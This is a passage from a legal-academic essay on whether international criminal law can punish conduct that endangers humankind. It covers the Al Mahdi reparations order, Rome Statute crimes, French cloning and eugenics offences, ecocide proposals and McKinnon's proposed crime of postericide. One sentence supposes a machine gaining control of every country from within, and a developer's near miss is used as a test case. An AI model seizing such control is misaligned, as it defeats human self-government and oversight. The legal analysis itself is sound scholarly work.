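The judges were stricter about deaths than about lost tourism. They required proof, on the balance of probabilities, that Al Mahdi was the actual and foreseeable cause of each kind of harm. Some applicants reported that relatives had died during the attack, but gave few details. The judges could not tell who had caused the deaths or whether Al Mahdi could have foreseen them, so they awarded nothing for them. They could accept a rough estimate of lost tourism because they already knew that he had destroyed the shrines and that this had kept some visitors away.

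The order is a narrow precedent for claims on humankind's behalf. The prosecution did not need to prove harm to the international community to convict Al Mahdi, because the Statute already made the attack a crime. The attack had destroyed the buildings, so the case does not help with a danger that never materialised. The euro has value mainly as an acknowledgment, since the judges expressly declined to calculate any loss beyond Timbuktu. But the order shows that the court can recognise a collective harm and find a body to receive an award for it.

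Even this is hard to reconcile with the definition of a victim in Rule 85 of the International Criminal Court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*. Victims are natural persons who "have suffered harm" as a result of a crime within the court's jurisdiction. They can also be organisations or institutions that have suffered direct harm to certain property, such as places of worship, schools, hospitals and historic monuments. The international community is neither a natural person nor, in the ordinary sense, an institution that owned the shrines. The judges avoided the problem by treating the euro as a symbolic gesture.

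Aggression raises the same question, because the invaded state is an obvious victim but Rule 85 does not name states. Pobjie, in *Victims of the Crime of Aggression*, accepts that judges could interpret the rule liberally to include them, but argues against it because states would gain little and other victims would lose out. The same objection would apply to humankind if it had to share a limited fund with people who had lost their homes.

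Rule 85 governs who may take part in proceedings and receive reparations, not whether there has been a crime. A conviction for incitement that nobody acted on might be valid even if no one qualified as a victim under the rule. People who are not yet born cannot have suffered harm, and neither can people who were in danger without knowing it. A court could therefore try someone for a new crime of endangering humankind even if the case had no victims under the rule.

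### The four test cases under Article 7

The near miss meets almost none of Article 7's requirements. Nobody died, so there is no murder or extermination. People who learn of the danger afterwards may be badly frightened, but the developer did not intend to cause them great suffering. The company may well have had a policy, recorded in its board minutes, but the policy was to build something, and the civilians it endangered were not the target.

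The untraceable deaths come much closer to meeting the statute's requirements. A million people have died, and extermination does not require the victims to be named. But the unnamed dead in the Rwandan cases had plainly been killed by someone, whereas here the only proof of killing is statistical. The wording "killed one or more persons" could cover such deaths, though judges might well hesitate to convict without a single identifiable killing.

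Even if the judges accepted the statistics, the prosecutor would still have to prove an attack directed against civilians. Factory owners who knowingly poison their customers for profit have the intent that Article 30 requires for the deaths, but their policy is to sell a product, not to attack civilians. If a government released the same substance over a rebellious province to kill its inhabitants, every element of a crime against humanity could be present, and only the medical evidence would be unusual.

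The delayed harm is hard to prosecute as murder because murder is complete only when someone dies, and by then the defendant will have been dead for more than a century. Article 29 sets no time limit on prosecuting the court's crimes, but the court cannot try a dead defendant. A prosecutor acting now could allege an attempt if the defendant meant to kill the people of the future. The court would then have to decide whether people who don't exist yet can be a civilian population, and whether a crime that is still to come is one that "does not occur". The ban on analogy makes a conviction unlikely, and a defendant who was only indifferent to what would happen had no intent to kill.

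Of the listed acts, persecution looks closest to covering the loss of self-government, since it is the severe and intentional deprivation of fundamental rights. But the offender must target an identifiable group because of its identity, and the persecution must be connected with another listed act or another of the court's crimes. Rulers who take political power away from everyone equally, without violence, do not meet either requirement. Their conduct is also not apartheid, which requires one racial group to dominate another, or enslavement, which requires someone to treat people as property.

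A takeover that began with the imprisonment of dissidents would be easier to prosecute, but the charges would cover the imprisonment and persecution, not the permanent loss. If one state conquered all the others, its leaders could be guilty of aggression. That crime requires a state to use armed force against another state, so it would not cover a small group or a machine that gained control of every country from within.

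### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

Genocide has had its own treaty since 1948, but crimes against humanity have none. The International Law Commission finished draft articles for one in 2019. As Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025) explains, the UN General Assembly decided in late 2024 to negotiate a convention at a conference that will meet for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029. A preparatory committee met from 19 to 30 January 2026 and is due to hold its second session from 12 to 15 April 2027.

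The draft barely changes the definition. The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group* reports that the Commission dropped the Rome Statute's definition of gender but never considered other changes or additional crimes on their merits. The draft therefore still requires an attack, a policy and a civilian population, and the near miss falls outside it for the same reasons as before.

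The draft does allow for more kinds of defendant than the Statute. It would require states, where appropriate and subject to their own law, to allow legal persons such as companies to be held liable. That would help with the untraceable deaths, where it may be impossible to prove what any one employee knew. But a company would still be liable only if it took part in an attack on civilians.

Governments had until 30 April 2026 to submit amendments for the text that the conference will consider. In 2023, according to United Nations coverage of the debate, Britain had already suggested that governments reflect on the definition, noting that it does not specifically list forced marriage, and El Salvador had asked for broader protection against enforced disappearance. The human rights organisation ECCHR wants to add gender apartheid, the systematic oppression of women and girls and of LGBTQI+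 people. These changes would protect more people from more kinds of abuse, but none would make it an offence merely to put people in danger.

International Law Blog's *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes against Humanity* (2026) reviews proposed amendments that would strengthen states' collective duty to prevent these crimes and set up a body to monitor the convention. A duty to prevent could let governments act before anyone dies, which is needed in the near-miss case. But the duty would cover only crimes against humanity as the convention defines them, so it would not apply to a danger that arises from recklessness.

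Governments can still propose amendments during the negotiations, and one could ask for an offence of endangering humankind, though the proposal would probably meet resistance. Jordan, for example, told the United Nations that it saw advantages in keeping the Rome Statute's definition even though not every state has joined the court. If the two treaties defined the same crime differently, a state that belonged to both would have to apply one definition at home while the court in The Hague applied another. A separate offence with its own name would avoid that problem.

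## Crimes against the human species and the environment in force or under negotiation

France's Penal Code has contained separate "crimes against the human species" since 2004, and a prosecutor who charges one of them does not have to show that the accused hurt anybody. Several countries have enacted a version of ecocide, a crime of severe environmental damage, and three Pacific island states want to add it to the Rome Statute. The people who drafted these offences also had to describe a crime against an interest that everyone shares, although human extinction was not their main concern.

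### Eugenics and cloning in the French Penal Code

The 2004 bioethics law placed the new crimes directly after crimes against humanity, according to the *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004*, a summary by AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. Both categories come before murder in the Code. Article 214-1 covers eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons, and Article 214-2 covers reproductive cloning. Each crime carries up to thirty years in prison, the same maximum as murder, and a fine of 7.5 million euros.

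The cloning offence is fairly precise. The text in French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code* covers any intervention aimed at creating "a child genetically identical to another person", living or dead. The prosecutor has to prove the intervention and its purpose, but not a birth or even a pregnancy. The defence could still argue that a clone made by moving a cell nucleus into another woman's egg is not genetically identical, because the egg keeps its own mitochondrial genes. The French article doesn't define the term, whereas a 1998 Council of Europe protocol with nearly the same wording specifies that only the genes in the nucleus have to match.

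The eugenics offence is vaguer, because the Code does not define a eugenic practice. It is also older than the 2004 law. AP-HP's *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995* (1995) describes it as part of the 1994 bioethics laws, when it appeared much further back in the Code under the heading "protection of the human species". The offence depends on the word "organise". French doctors may offer prenatal tests, and most couples who learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome choose an abortion, but each couple decides for itself, so nobody organises the result. A programme that pressed couples towards that choice might be a crime, but the article does not specify how much pressure would be enough.

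Preparing these crimes in a group carries a heavier penalty than committing one alone. Under Article 214-4, a person who joins a group formed to prepare either crime faces life imprisonment once someone has taken a concrete step. Another provision punishes propaganda or advertising for eugenics or reproductive cloning. A member of the Assemblée nationale summarised Article 214-4 in a written question asking how the government would apply the new offences to sects that build their doctrine on such practices. The question probably referred to the Raelians, a religious movement whose associated company, Clonaid, had claimed in December 2002, without offering proof, that a cloned baby had been born.

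Prosecutors have thirty years to bring a charge, and if a cloned child is born, the period starts only when that child comes of age. Crimes against humanity have no time limit in French law, so the legislature evidently considered the new crimes less grave. There seem to be no reported convictions under either article, which means that no court has had to decide how to interpret their wording. The absence of cloning convictions is unsurprising, since nobody is known to have produced a cloned child.

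### What the French offences protect

The principle behind these crimes is in the Civil Code. French Business Law's *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code* begins with the rule that no one may harm "the integrity of the human species". The article then bans organised eugenics and reproductive cloning. It also bans changing genetic characteristics to modify a person's descendants, with an exception for research on preventing and treating disease.

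It is hard to see how one cloned child could damage the species, since one copied genome would not noticeably reduce the genetic variety of eight billion people. The child is not obviously worse off either, because he or she would not exist without the cloning. Physical danger is a better reason for the ban. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and an experiment with similar odds would be appalling in humans. But that reason supports an offence of dangerous medical experimentation, not one that ranks beside genocide, and it would no longer apply if the technique became safe.

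The offences make more sense if "species" refers to humanness. On this reading, someone who copies an existing person, or runs a programme that decides who will be born, claims control over other people that nobody should have. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a similar argument in 2001, when he warned that people whose genes someone else had designed might not see themselves as having sole authorship of their own lives. This argument is weaker against cloning, since identical twins also share their genes and nobody thinks them any less free. It is more convincing against organised selection, because several twentieth-century governments sterilised or killed people they considered unfit.

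The French Civil Code forbids inheritable genetic changes, but neither of the two crimes against the human species in the Penal Code covers them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. If he had worked in France, a prosecutor would have struggled to charge him with a crime against the human species, because the girls were not copies of anyone and he was not running a programme of selection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it an offence to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos.

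### The proposed treaty on cloning and inheritable changes

In 2002, three health lawyers, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, proposed that the world treat human reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic alteration as crimes against humanity. Their paper, *Protecting the Endangered Human*, contains a draft convention "on the preservation of the human species". It would oblige states to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cells deliberately altered in an inheritable way.

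The three lawyers fear that inheritable changes could eventually produce people so different that they, or everyone else, regard them as a new species. One group might then decide that the other was inferior or dangerous, and enslave or kill it. Human rights would also lose their foundation, which the lawyers believe is a nature that all human beings share. They conclude that no scientist, company or country has the right to take this step for everyone else.

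Each stage of this prediction is speculative. A change that removes a hereditary disease would not create a new species, and cloning copies a genome that already exists, so these are odd grounds for banning it. "Crime against humanity" is also a poor label, since a doctor who implants an altered embryo is not taking part in an attack on civilians. But the point about authority is good and does not depend on the prediction. One laboratory should not decide alone on something that could irreversibly change everyone's future, and neither should the developer in the near miss.

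The United Nations tried to negotiate a narrower treaty. In 2001, France and Germany asked for a ban on reproductive cloning, which almost every government supported. But a group that included the United States and Costa Rica insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. Governments could not agree on the treaty's scope, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

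### Ecocide as a crime of endangerment

The American biologist Arthur Galston seems to have been the first to use the word "ecocide", in 1970. In late 2020, a campaign group called the Stop Ecocide Foundation brought together twelve lawyers, who wrote the definition now most discussed. The foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" that they will cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment".

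The damage must be severe. It must also be either widespread, for example because it crosses a border or affects an entire species, or long-term, meaning that nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. This threshold is a compromise between two existing treaties. A 1976 convention against using the environment as a weapon applies if the damage is widespread, long-lasting or severe, while the Rome Statute's environmental war crime requires damage that is widespread, long-term and severe.

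The lawyers describe ecocide as a crime of endangerment, in which a person is guilty of creating a dangerous situation, whether or not the damage occurs. An executive could therefore be convicted of ordering a reckless dumping operation even if the coastguard stopped the ship before it dumped anything. No human being has to be in danger either, because damage to a glacier or a coral reef can be severe enough to qualify.

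The mental element is also easier to prove than the virtual certainty that the International Criminal Court usually requires. The drafters thought the usual standard would excuse people who knowingly ran a high risk of disaster, so they chose one close to recklessness. To protect ordinary economic activity, they also required the act to be unlawful or wanton. "Wanton" means in reckless disregard of damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Building a railway, for example, may do severe and lasting damage without being a crime.

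Most of the laws that legislatures and regional bodies have actually adopted are more cautious:

| Text | Damage that the gravest offence concerns | Must the damage occur? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 expert definition | Severe, and either widespread or long-term | No |
| Ukraine's criminal code | Mass destruction of plants or animals, poisoning of air or water, or another act that may cause an environmental disaster | Not for the last kind of act |
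| France's ecocide offence (2021) | Serious damage likely to last at least seven years | Yes |
| Belgium's new criminal code (2024) | Serious, widespread and long-term | Yes |
| EU Environmental Crime Directive (2024) | Destruction of a large or valuable ecosystem, or widespread and substantial damage to it that is irreversible or long-lasting | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention (2025) | Similar to the EU directive | Yes |

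Belgium's offence requires a deliberate illegal act by someone who knows that it causes the damage. Individuals face up to twenty years in prison. For acts within Belgium, the offence applies only to breaches of federal law or of international rules that bind the federal government. This limits it to matters such as the North Sea and nuclear waste, because Belgium's regions make most of the country's environmental law.

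The gravest offence in the EU directive can cover conduct comparable to ecocide, according to the preamble, but the directive does not create a crime by that name. Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least eight years for that offence. Some of the lesser offences apply when illegal conduct is merely likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, so the directive punishes endangerment, but only at this lower level. The Council of Europe's convention, which is open to a wider group of countries, has much the same structure.

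Member states had until May 2026 to put the directive into national law. Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of twelve countries that have made ecocide or an equivalent an offence, most recently Mauritius in April 2026. These laws can differ a great deal, as the table shows.

### The proposal to amend the Rome Statute

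Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa asked the members of the International Criminal Court in September 2024 to make ecocide the court's fifth crime, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later backed them. The text in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) repeats the expert definition word for word and adds draft elements that a prosecutor would have to prove. These elements somewhat broaden "wanton", because a person who failed to compare the damage with the benefits can also show reckless disregard. The explanatory notes suggest that members could allow a defence for people who took every care to obey environmental law but missed a hidden legal defect.

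More than two years later, the amendment was still pending. Global Voices reported on 20 November 2026 that the next question was whether members would formally advance it at the assembly that opened on 30 November. Adoption would require a two-thirds majority, and the new crime would bind only the members that accepted it. The court could not prosecute the crime if it was committed by a citizen of a member that had not accepted it, or on that member's territory.

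States could take a long time to accept ecocide as a crime. The 2017 amendment on biological weapons ought to be uncontroversial, but according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties only 22 members had ratified it by November 2024. Criminalising ecocide would threaten far more powerful economic interests.

A second option is to include an environmental crime in the planned convention on crimes against humanity. By March 2026, fifty-nine states had said they were open to this, according to Christopher Lentz, a lecturer at the University of Chicago Law School. This option might attract more support than a fifth crime, but if the convention kept its present structure, the prosecutor would still have to prove an attack on a civilian population. Ecocide does not require such an attack, which is one of its main advantages.

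### Vague words and the place of nature

In 1919 the United States objected that the laws of humanity were too uncertain for a criminal court, and the same objection applies to "wanton". A contributor to the ICC Forum, an online debate about the court, argues that "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" are just as uncertain, because the definition sets no numerical threshold for them and leaves judges to weigh science and economics case by case.

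The Stop Ecocide Foundation experts considered defining "widespread" by area, as earlier interpretations had done with figures of several hundred or several thousand square kilometres. They rejected such limits because someone could poison thousands of people in a single city, and because damage to the climate has no definite area. They also point out that the Rome Statute already uses "wantonly" for the destruction of property in war, but there judges compare the destruction with military necessity, a much narrower consideration than all the social and economic benefits of a mine or a dam.

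In *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* (May 2026), Killean suggests keeping the general definition of ecocide but adding examples of prohibited acts. In the same debate, the Kenyan legal scholar Rosemary Mwanza argues that the underlying wrong is already clearer than critics admit. The International Court of Justice held in July 2025 that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, even when many countries contribute to it. Any harm grave enough to be ecocide would almost certainly fall under that duty.

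Mwanza's argument shows that the crime would not be completely new, but an executive couldn't use it to work out which conduct is criminal. A state's duty to regulate carefully is different from a rule about which projects could lead to prison for their managers. Killean's examples would make the limit clearer, and so would numerical thresholds like the French requirement that the damage last at least seven years. With that threshold, however, a polluter whose damage will last only six years escapes the gravest charge.

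Another objection is that the definition gives too much weight to human interests. *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism* (2023) makes this criticism in its title. Killean explains that if damage is criminal only when it clearly outweighs the benefits, then destroying a unique forest is acceptable if it makes enough people rich. She would forbid some results outright, such as the extinction of a species. She also notes that a forest or a river could not receive reparations from the court.

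Christina Voigt, one of the twelve experts, replied that a definition centred entirely on nature would have been harder for governments to accept. The Canadian law professor Darryl Robinson adds that without some comparison of harms and benefits, the crime would cover much of what people do to house and feed themselves. These seem good reasons to keep the comparison for most projects, but they are weaker for irreversible damage on the largest scale. A 1977 protocol on the law of war provides a precedent for treating such damage differently, since it forbids widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage whatever the military advantage.

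### Who would end up in court

Some critics fear that prosecutors would use the crime of ecocide against people who are already marginalised. The definition includes cumulative acts, so it might cover poor farmers who together clear a large part of a forest. A government that wants their land would find it much easier to arrest them than to arrest the directors of a foreign oil company.

Rules on jurisdiction would also limit a crime of ecocide at the International Criminal Court. China, India and the United States, the three largest emitters of greenhouse gases, are not members. When members added new war crimes in 2010, they agreed to exempt the citizens and territory of non-members and of members that had not accepted the change. If they did the same for ecocide, the court could not prosecute American executives even if they destroyed a reef in Vanuatu. The court also cannot try companies,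 and Killean warns that convicting one executive may let the company that profited regain its respectability.

Supporters can answer that some offenders are out of reach for every international crime, and that nobody wants to repeal the law on genocide for that reason. The high threshold for damage also gives the farmers some protection. National prosecutors do not need the International Criminal Court's permission, and a country that enacts the offence can often charge companies as well. But relying on national prosecutions makes the Rome Statute less important to the campaign than the campaign's publicity suggests.

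The International Criminal Court may not be able to take on a new crime. In December 2025 it had warrants or surrender requests outstanding for 33 people. On 9 October 2026 the United States, which had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, imposed sanctions on the whole institution but allowed certain dealings to continue for six months. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes this period as an ultimatum to member countries to meet American demands. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products and paid part of its staff's salaries in advance, and that seven countries announced their withdrawal within a year.

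Lentz concludes that members should add ecocide only if they also give the court the money and cooperation to enforce it. Jojo Mehta, who leads the ecocide campaign, is more optimistic, saying in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* that the initiative has advanced "at rocket speed". Both views have merit, because most of the progress has been in national and European law. Prosecutors in The Hague can also address environmental damage without an amendment, and in December 2025 they published a policy on damage that forms part of the court's existing crimes.

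### How narrow the conduct has to be

Ecocide would cover two of the four test cases better than any existing international crime. In the delayed-harm case, a prosecutor could bring the charge now, without waiting for the damage or identifying anyone who will suffer from it, if the person responsible knew the danger. In the untraceable-deaths case, the prosecutor would only have to show that the company knew its release was likely to cause severe and widespread environmental damage, not which cancers it caused. The company's managers could still defend the release by pointing to its benefits, unless it was illegal.

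The near miss is harder to prosecute. If the danger is a virus that kills only people, the prosecutor could argue that human beings are part of the biosphere, which the definition includes in the environment, but judges, who must interpret crimes strictly, might disagree. A more serious obstacle is that the definition requires a substantial likelihood of harm, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 is too low. The same threshold applies to poisoning a lake and to ending all human life, although a much smaller chance of ending all human life should be enough. The definition does not cover the loss of self-government, which is not environmental harm, and the French offences would apply only if the new rulers also organised the selection of persons or cloned people.

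Both models show that a legislature can protect a collective interest directly, without including an individual victim in the definition of the crime. The French cloning offence does this even though the meaning of "the integrity of the human species" is unclear, because a scientist can tell from Article 214-2 what is prohibited. The interest protected by an ecocide offence is easier to understand, but it is much harder to know in advance whether a project is permitted or criminal.

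An offence covering near misses would need to prohibit an act as clearly defined as cloning. It could ban building a particular kind of pathogen without a licence, however small the chance of a pandemic. A list of such acts would miss some dangers, as the French list missed gene editing, and legislators would have to keep updating it. McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide instead defines the conduct by its capacity to bring humanity close to extinction. This covers dangers nobody has listed but makes it harder to know what the crime includes.

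## Proposed crimes of endangering or destroying humanity

In 2017, the political theorist McKinnon proposed adding postericide to international criminal law. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". A rival proposal is omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. During the Cold War, writers used that word for nuclear war. A paper posted in 2021 on the research archive SSRN argues that omnicide should be an international crime with its own treaty. The developer in the near miss was reckless but did not want anyone to die, so only postericide could apply.

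### Extinction mechanisms

Neither the number of people left nor closeness in time works as a definition of near extinction. Inbreeding in a very small population might cause so many birth defects that the species could not recover, but McKinnon points out that a benign artificial intelligence might one day manage human reproduction so well that even a tiny population was safe. Our ancestors in east Africa may have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, few enough for one epidemic to wipe them out, yet for thousands of years their extinction was not imminent.

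McKinnon therefore looks for an "extinction mechanism", a process already under way that would end the species if it continued. The process may kill people a few at a time or build up to a single event. Humankind could be near extinction in this sense while billions of people are still alive. Conduct creates a danger of near extinction if it starts such a mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

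McKinnon gives two examples, both about the climate. In one, a narcissistic American president who thinks global warming is a hoax leaves the Paris Agreement. China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil fuel company quietly pays for research on spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Governments later hire the company to cool the planet this way while they give up fossil fuels, but they give them up too slowly. Within fifty years the company collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops, and warming quickly reaches 7°C or more. McKinnon uses these stories to show that people can already do things that might qualify, without claiming that anyone in them is guilty.

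### Human security as a public good

McKinnon bases the crime on the loss of human security suffered by people who live in a state of near extinction. She does not base it on the badness of extinction itself, whether that lies in the lost future that concerned Parfit, the damage to our own projects that Scheffler describes, or some aesthetic loss.

On a thin conception, security means protection from threats to life and limb. The United Nations Development Programme's 1994 report used a thicker one, which also covers income, food, health, the environment, community and political rights. On either conception, security extends over time, because freedom from violence today is worth little if you can't rely on it tomorrow. McKinnon therefore thinks institutions that protect security must also consider people not yet born.

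McKinnon hesitates to call security an individual right because that would imply a duty to have children. If most people freely decided to have none, humankind would be close to extinction within a century. If everyone had a right to security that others must respect, the childless would then be violating the rights of everyone alive, including their own. McKinnon instead follows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in treating security as a public good, like a flood barrier that protects a whole town without anyone attending to each house. This avoids a duty to have children, but does not explain who must refrain from damaging the good. McKinnon says that ordinary people who emit greenhouse gases in their daily lives do nothing wrong, and that only agents with unusual influence, such as states and large companies, can commit the crime.

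One of McKinnon's cases is awkward for this account. If a particle collider made a black hole that killed everyone in an instant, nobody would live in fear, go hungry or watch a state collapse. If the only damage is what people suffer during near extinction, the instant end seems less bad than a slow decline that some people survive. McKinnon could answer that security is a fact about people's prospects, and that everyone's prospects were terrible the day before, whether or not they knew it. But then the crime would depend mostly on the danger of being killed, and the thick conception of security would be unnecessary.

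Still, leaving out the value of the future has a practical advantage. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses how to count the generations that would be lost if an experiment destroyed the planet, assuming humanity might otherwise last another billion years. With a constant population of eight billion, living a hundred years each, that would mean 80 million billion further lives. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then carry an expected loss of 80,000 lives. A criminal court that used such figures could convict almost anyone who did anything new. If it counted only the living, the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of a life.

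### Conduct of a dangerous type

McKinnon compares the offence with drunk driving. A driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if they were in no danger of hitting anyone, because drunk driving is a dangerous type of conduct. A 1993 case shows the advantage of this approach. The Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody developed the disease because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. An offence of spraying anthrax would cover the act whether or not that batch could cause disease.

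But postericide would be harder to prove than drunk driving, which has a measurable limit. In England, the prosecutor has to show more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, or the equivalent in breath or urine. The type of conduct McKinnon describes creates or worsens an extinction mechanism, and no comparable measurement can show that. The prosecutor would have to show what the developer's product could do, which is the causal question that the drunk-driving model is supposed to avoid. This makes postericide more like dangerous driving, where the court has to judge the danger of the particular conduct. McKinnon mentions both offences as models without distinguishing them.

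Her wording also varies in a way that affects the near miss. In one place, the conduct must be "fit to create" an extinction mechanism, and in another it must actually create one. The developer ran a 1-in-10,000 risk of starting something that would have killed everyone, but nothing started, so only the "fit to create" version covers that case. She probably intends that version, since she calls postericide an inchoate offence, meaning one that is complete before any harm occurs.

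McKinnon does not want to require an exact probability. She adopts three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people ought to ignore questions of probability once a minimal level of likelihood has been passed:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. The loss is likely enough to matter, because the mechanism that would cause it is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating.
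3. Preventing the loss does not cost too much, given its size and the other important uses of the resources.

These conditions are sensible for climate change. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure their build-up, but they cannot give a reliable probability of extinction. McKinnon cites a figure of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century, from the British government's Stern Review, but this was an assumption in an economic analysis, not a measurement. Shue's conditions explain why a government should act without a better number. It is less clear that they justify imprisoning someone, since they set no minimum probability and McKinnon leaves the costs of prevention aside.

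### May's group requirement

McKinnon also has to show that existing theories of international criminal law can accommodate the crime she proposes. May's theory seems to exclude it, because he normally requires offenders to attack people as members of a group smaller than humankind. An extinction mechanism threatens people simply because they are human, whatever their religion or nationality.

McKinnon drops this requirement because she questions the reason for it. May thinks that attacking someone for their ethnicity or religion denies their individuality, because they did not choose to be treated as a member of the group. McKinnon replies that nobody chooses to have their basic rights violated. Every such violation therefore puts its victim in a group they did not choose, the group of victims, so the requirement does not rule out any of these violations. She also agrees with Altman and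 Wellman that harming people's humanity does not harm humankind as a whole.

Her reply passes a little too quickly over the real difference between choosing a victim for being Jewish and stabbing whoever happens to be nearby, even though neither victim agreed to it. But May uses that difference to decide which crimes concern outsiders, and a danger to everyone concerns outsiders on any view. He also allows exceptions, such as the bombing of Hiroshima. So the group requirement could remain for persecution without applying to extinction.

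McKinnon prefers Altman and Wellman's theory, which would permit international prosecutions when a state commits or allows widespread violations of basic rights. She argues that a danger of near extinction makes those rights less secure for everyone. But a right can be insecure before anyone has violated it, so she has to extend the theory from violations to dangers.

### A wrong to future people or to contemporaries

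Duff holds that a person is responsible as something, for something and to someone. McKinnon uses this to offer two accounts of whom the offender must answer to. On the intergenerational account, people alive today answer to future people as fellow members of a political community of all human beings. On the intragenerational account, they answer to each other, because justice among contemporaries includes preserving just institutions for those who come later.

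McKinnon seems to have started from the intergenerational account, since the abstract for a seminar she gave in 2016 begins with the growing vulnerability of future people. That account faces the non-identity problem, because the people who suffer when the spraying stops in her second example might not have existed without the scheme.

The intragenerational account avoids this problem because the people wronged exist whatever the offender does. For example, two sisters might promise each other to keep their parents' library for their grandchildren. If one burns it, she wrongs the other, whichever grandchildren are later born and even if none are. But the sisters made a promise, and most people have never promised each other anything about the year 2226. McKinnon therefore needs a duty that exists without an agreement, and she relies on her earlier work on justice for it. The intragenerational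 account is still clearly better for a court, because a living person can demand an answer while the defendant can still give one.

McKinnon still treats the crime as having victims. She writes that reckless offenders "endanger their victims", who are everyone whose security is at stake, and this is why the conduct deserves punishment. But victims are not part of the crime's definition, so the prosecutor would not have to name anyone or prove that anyone suffered, just as with drunk driving.

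If insecurity were enough to qualify as harm under the International Criminal Court's rules, everyone would count as a victim, and eight billion people could apply to take part in the proceedings and ask for reparations. To keep trials manageable, a statute would have to deny them victim status or provide for someone to represent them all.

### Is endangerment new to international law?

International criminal law has some precedent for crimes of endangerment, although McKinnon claims it has none. Under the Rome Statute, an unlawful medical experiment on a prisoner is a war crime if it seriously endangers the prisoner's health. Opinio Juris' *Can Ecocide Save the Planet?* (2020) quotes another example, the war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive environmental damage. The post adds that other international crimes committed by destroying the environment require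 harm to people.

Treaties outside the Rome Statute go further. The 1971 Montreal Convention on aviation requires states to punish violence against a person on board an aircraft in flight if it is "likely to endanger the safety of that aircraft". A 1980 convention requires the same for unlawful handling of nuclear material that is likely to cause death or serious injury. McKinnon could reply that these are not international crimes in the strict sense. Heller (2017) explains in *What Is an International Crime?* that nearly all states, tribunals and scholars reserve that term for acts that are universally criminal under international law. These treaties, by contrast, bind only the states that join them and leave prosecution to national courts.

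The same strictness weakens her precedent of torture, which she cites as an offence that does not depend on its outcome. Heller notes disagreement about whether torture is an international crime, and its usual definition requires severe pain or suffering. Incitement to genocide would have been a better example.

She also overstates how new a recklessness standard would be when she says every existing offence requires intention. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, and the trial judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. International criminal law does lack an offence of recklessly creating a danger in peacetime. Postericide would be new in that respect, though each of its parts has a precedent somewhere.

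### Technologies with no accident record

Legislators can set an alcohol limit for drivers because there have been many crashes to study. When Britain adopted its limit in 1967, it could use an American study that compared thousands of drivers who had been in accidents with thousands who had not. Nobody can do a similar study of human extinction, because it could happen only once and would leave no one to study it.

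Shue's conditions are hardest to satisfy for the newest technologies. McKinnon distinguishes environmental catastrophes, whose mechanisms scientists know from theory or evidence, from technological ones involving AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology or particle colliders, which they understand far less well. Her proposed crime therefore seems to suit global warming and nuclear war better than the newer technologies that worry many supporters of such a law.

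Other evidence can partly substitute for an accident record. Physicists judged colliders safe partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions with the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. A virus has no such natural test, but the steps that make it dangerous can be assessed separately. Laboratories know something about how often pathogens escape, and animal experiments give some idea of how easily a strain spreads. A legislature could use that evidence to prohibit unlicensed work on airborne viruses above a certain lethality. For AI systems, it could use tests for particular dangerous abilities, though nobody yet knows what chance of disaster a given score implies. Such limits would give defendants fair warning, but they would be cautious guesses, and breaking one would be clearer evidence of disobedience than of danger to humankind. That would justify a modest offence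 with a modest penalty, but not one that ranks with genocide.

### Recklessness when experts disagree

Whether someone is reckless depends on how much risk is unacceptable. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises that question only once a system's track record is known. In the near miss, the developer knows that the risk is 1 in 10,000, but real developers are more likely to have many conflicting opinions about it.

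Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million, three at 1 in 10,000 and two at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 500, almost entirely because of the two most pessimistic experts. A prosecutor would quote the average, and the defendant would reply that half of the experts thought the danger was negligible. It seems unfair to convict someone of one of the worst crimes for believing those five experts, unless there was something wrong with how they were chosen.

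*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on states' duties to regulate AI, takes a stricter view. It argues that developers know they can't predict what their systems will do, so a system's complexity should not reduce their responsibility, and going ahead despite a grave risk should increase it. This is persuasive when the developer accepts that the risk is grave, but it does not help when experts disagree about whether it is.

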